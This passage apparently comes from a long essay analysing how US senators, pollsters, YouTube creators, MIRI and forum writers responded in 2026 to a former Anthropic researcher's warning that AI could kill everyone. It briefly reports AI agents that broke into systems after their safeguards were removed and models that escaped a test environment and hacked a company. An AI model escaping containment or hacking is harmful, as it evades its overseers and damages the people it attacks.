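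These would be the right things to ask for if Coxon had alleged misconduct, but his main factual claim was about what the people building AI believe. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that they held this belief and described similar fears among their colleagues. Their replies are weaker evidence that the belief is true than that people hold it, and an endorsement of the claim does not explain why AI might kill everyone.

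Forlini's point that the thread contained no demand was stronger. Coxon proposed no law, and he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". A friend who covers the arts asked Forlini what to do about the coming apocalypse, and the thread contained no answer. Others soon offered one. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes, the head of PauseAI, told supporters to spend the next few days only contacting politicians and journalists, joining protests and speaking out. He wanted President Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and Britain to convene a summit on such a treaty.

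The computer scientist Cal Newport gave the most technical reply. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system rather than from AI in general. An ordinary AI agent is a program that asks a language model what to do next, does it, reports the result to the model and asks again. Millions of programmers use such agents without disaster. In his view, the agents behind the summer's break-ins differed because their developers had given them hacking tools, removed the model's safeguards, put few limits on what the programs would carry out, and left them running unsupervised, sometimes for days.

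Newport doubts that such agents can become superintelligent, but he thinks they can do great harm, and he wants companies to stop making them more powerful. His demand is clearer than anything in the thread, but he gives no figures to support his claim that stopping would cost the companies almost nothing. His reaction also shows how candour can sound to an outsider, because he heard a company "bragging" about a weapon when Hubinger meant to admit a problem.

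### What senators did next

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a split over how far the bill should go. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the negotiators were considering whether to require companies to demonstrate reasonable precautions against harm.

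The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had united behind a plan. By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the committee would not act before the November election.

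The News International wrote on 12 September that the thread had put Senators Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar behind one bill. That was premature, since more than two weeks later Cruz was still saying they had no agreement. The thread also did not start the bill, because Thune and Klobuchar were building on legislation they had worked on in the previous Congress.

Other lawmakers used the moment to revive their own proposals. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a federal programme to test advanced AI, and Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that break-ins by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts". The warnings gave them an occasion to press their case, but in the quoted passage they based it on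 the break-ins.

Coxon was due to testify on 5 October at a New York City Council hearing on a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Fournes had warned supporters that the opportunity would last days rather than weeks. He was roughly right about the Senate talks, although Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it by December.

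### Polls before and after

Three American polls found successively higher levels of concern about AI, but they measured different things and so may not show a steady rise. In October 2025, 53 per cent of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The poll that Common Dreams reported the week after the thread found 63 per cent fearing that AI could end humanity. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

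But the pollsters asked different questions. More people will be concerned about a potential threat than will think destruction is likely, so the numbers might have risen from one poll to the next even if nobody had changed their mind. Other events that month could also have affected the polls. The heads of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown within a week of the thread, and AI stocks fell around the world.

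YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides a better comparison, between 2023 and September 2026. Concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent. The thread can explain at most part of the change, since three years of other news may also have affected opinion. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after the week's warnings, which again came from several people at once.

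The September polls give more evidence of which demands the public would accept. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards, and people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. Before Coxon resigned, most people already accepted that AI might be extremely dangerous. SmarterArticles imagines a reader who sees Hubinger's estimate and then asks a chatbot to draft an email, possibly within the hour.

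### A pledge promoted by video creators

Team Human tries to show politicians the extent of that agreement by collecting signatures. Its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks visitors to sign a 24-word statement that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and to call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. Visitors also give a postcode so that their own representative receives their signature.

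The messengers are YouTube creators, including Mark Rober, a science presenter with 83.1 million subscribers, and Kurzgesagt, an animation channel with 25.6 million. They signed for different reasons, as did the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. The channel Joseph's Machines cited the AI models that escaped a test environment in July and hacked a company. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment and was worried about critical thinking, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation.

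The page below the pledge is more detailed and more demanding. It lists scams, deepfakes and children raised by algorithms before extinction, roughly the order Engagious recommends. It then proposes tracking AI chips and creating an international watchdog, and says that Team Human joins those who want no smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents. That is a conditional ban, and someone can sign the pledge to support a slowdown without wanting a ban. The Center for AI Safety could fairly present the signatures to lawmakers as support for the 24-word pledge, but it would be misleading to present them as support for a ban.

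Team Human advertises that its creators have more than 300 million subscribers. The figure counts a person who follows five of the channels as five subscribers, and it measures how many people might hear about the pledge rather than how many sign it. Programmes that train creators have the same difficulty. Akshyae Singh, whose eight-week Frame Fellowship teaches people to explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, told Transformer that people in the field rarely try anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will work. He has a point, because nobody can get such proof without trying, but somebody then has to measure the effect rather than the potential audience.

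A critic of these programmes argues that most of them make no political request. One channel with millions of views directs viewers to a newsletter. Another scheme, Plz Don't Kill Us, recruited dozens of creators who knew less about AI, gave them little guidance and told them they didn't have to post about it at all. The message that AI will kill everyone spread among them anyway. The scheme's organisers judged success by views per dollar, so a video that frightened a million people into doing nothing would count as a success.

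### "Do Not Accept"

In November 2026 MIRI launched "Do Not Accept", an advertising campaign made with the agency Don't Panic. Its message is that AI companies are signing the public up to risks it never agreed to. MIRI planned to show the video in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York.

In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user rcc doubted that the video would convince anyone new to the subject. Neither the video nor the website defines superintelligence, rcc argued, and viewers might confuse it with the "Super Intelligence" that President Trump had begun talking about. The video tells people that superintelligence threatens everything they love but doesn't explain why. An emotional appeal normally makes people feel bad about something and then asks them to stop it. This one makes viewers feel bad about extinction, which they already opposed, and then asks them to stop superintelligence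 without explaining how the two are connected.

Caleb Biddulph replied that many viewers already know the idea from films such as *The Terminator* and distrust AI companies anyway. He thought the name superintelligence more or less explained itself, and that many people respond better when an emotional appeal comes first and the arguments later. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because silence suggests that few people really care. rcc agreed with Biddulph about emotion but not about the films, writing that most people associate AI with bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about their mistakes, which are a long way from *The Terminator*.

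Polls show that most Americans already thought before the campaign that AI might destroy humanity, which supports Biddulph's view of what people have heard. The polls don't show that people know why it might. The Engagious focus groups give some support to each side, because participants readily named *The Terminator*, but as an example of science fiction. The video may not need an argument if MIRI mainly wants to remind people of a worry they already have. To persuade doubters, it could have included one sentence of explanation, for example that companies are building AI smarter than people and don't know how to control it. None of the commenters had any data on how viewers reacted.

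### Shock first and caveats later

Biddulph's view that arguments can follow emotion is a mild form of a plan that a contributor to a forum for effective altruists has defended at length. This writer had received nine emails about AI safety in one week, averaging 2,699 words each, and one of them strongly recommended a six-hour podcast. The plan runs as follows:

1. Most people have only a few minutes for the subject and see no reason to spend even that.
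2. A shocking line, without caveats or even justification, makes them look.
3. Once enough people are alarmed, stopping AI becomes something politicians can discuss.
4. Advocates can then begin to hedge and to explain the harder ideas.

The writer thought the title of MIRI's 2025 book had achieved the second step, but that the AI safety community then "killed all the momentum" by insisting on precision. Reviewers added scenarios in which things turn out well, and the public concluded that the issue was complicated and probably less worrying than it had sounded. The writer thought everyone should have joined in and said that everybody was likely to die.

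This plan goes beyond simplifying. The writer accepts that engaging content "exaggerates" and takes as a model a claim about trade by Donald Trump, whom the writer calls a liar. Buck Shlegeris and other reviewers could not honestly have joined in, because they did not believe that death was the likely result. Yudkowsky and Soares don't fit the plan either, because they wrote in their book that they were not exaggerating and so had no caveats to add later.

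The critics also probably did not waste the public's attention. Most of the careful reviews appeared on specialist forums and in small magazines, which few members of the public read. In October 2025, just after most of the reviews had come out, YouGov found that a majority expected AI to destroy humanity. The share might have been higher without the reviews, but nobody has shown that it fell.

No experiment has tested how trust changes when caveats come months after a shocking message. Van der Bles and her colleagues found that admitting uncertainty reduces trust only slightly, but their participants read the caveat together with the claim. The effect of a late caveat probably depends on whether it adds to the original message or contradicts it. Learning that experts disagree about the odds adds to the message that AI could kill everyone. But if an advocate said that everyone will die while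 privately putting the chance at 10 per cent, people who later learn this will know they were misled. The AI Impacts polls suggest that a low figure can also reassure people who had been imagining a higher one.

A bigger problem is that advocates can't keep the two stages apart, because specialists read the shocking line on the same day as everyone else and reporters ask them about it. Coxon's thread withstood their scrutiny because he had written that AI "could" kill everyone. If he had written that it would, Hubinger could hardly have replied that he was correct, since Hubinger said only that the chance was above 10 per cent.
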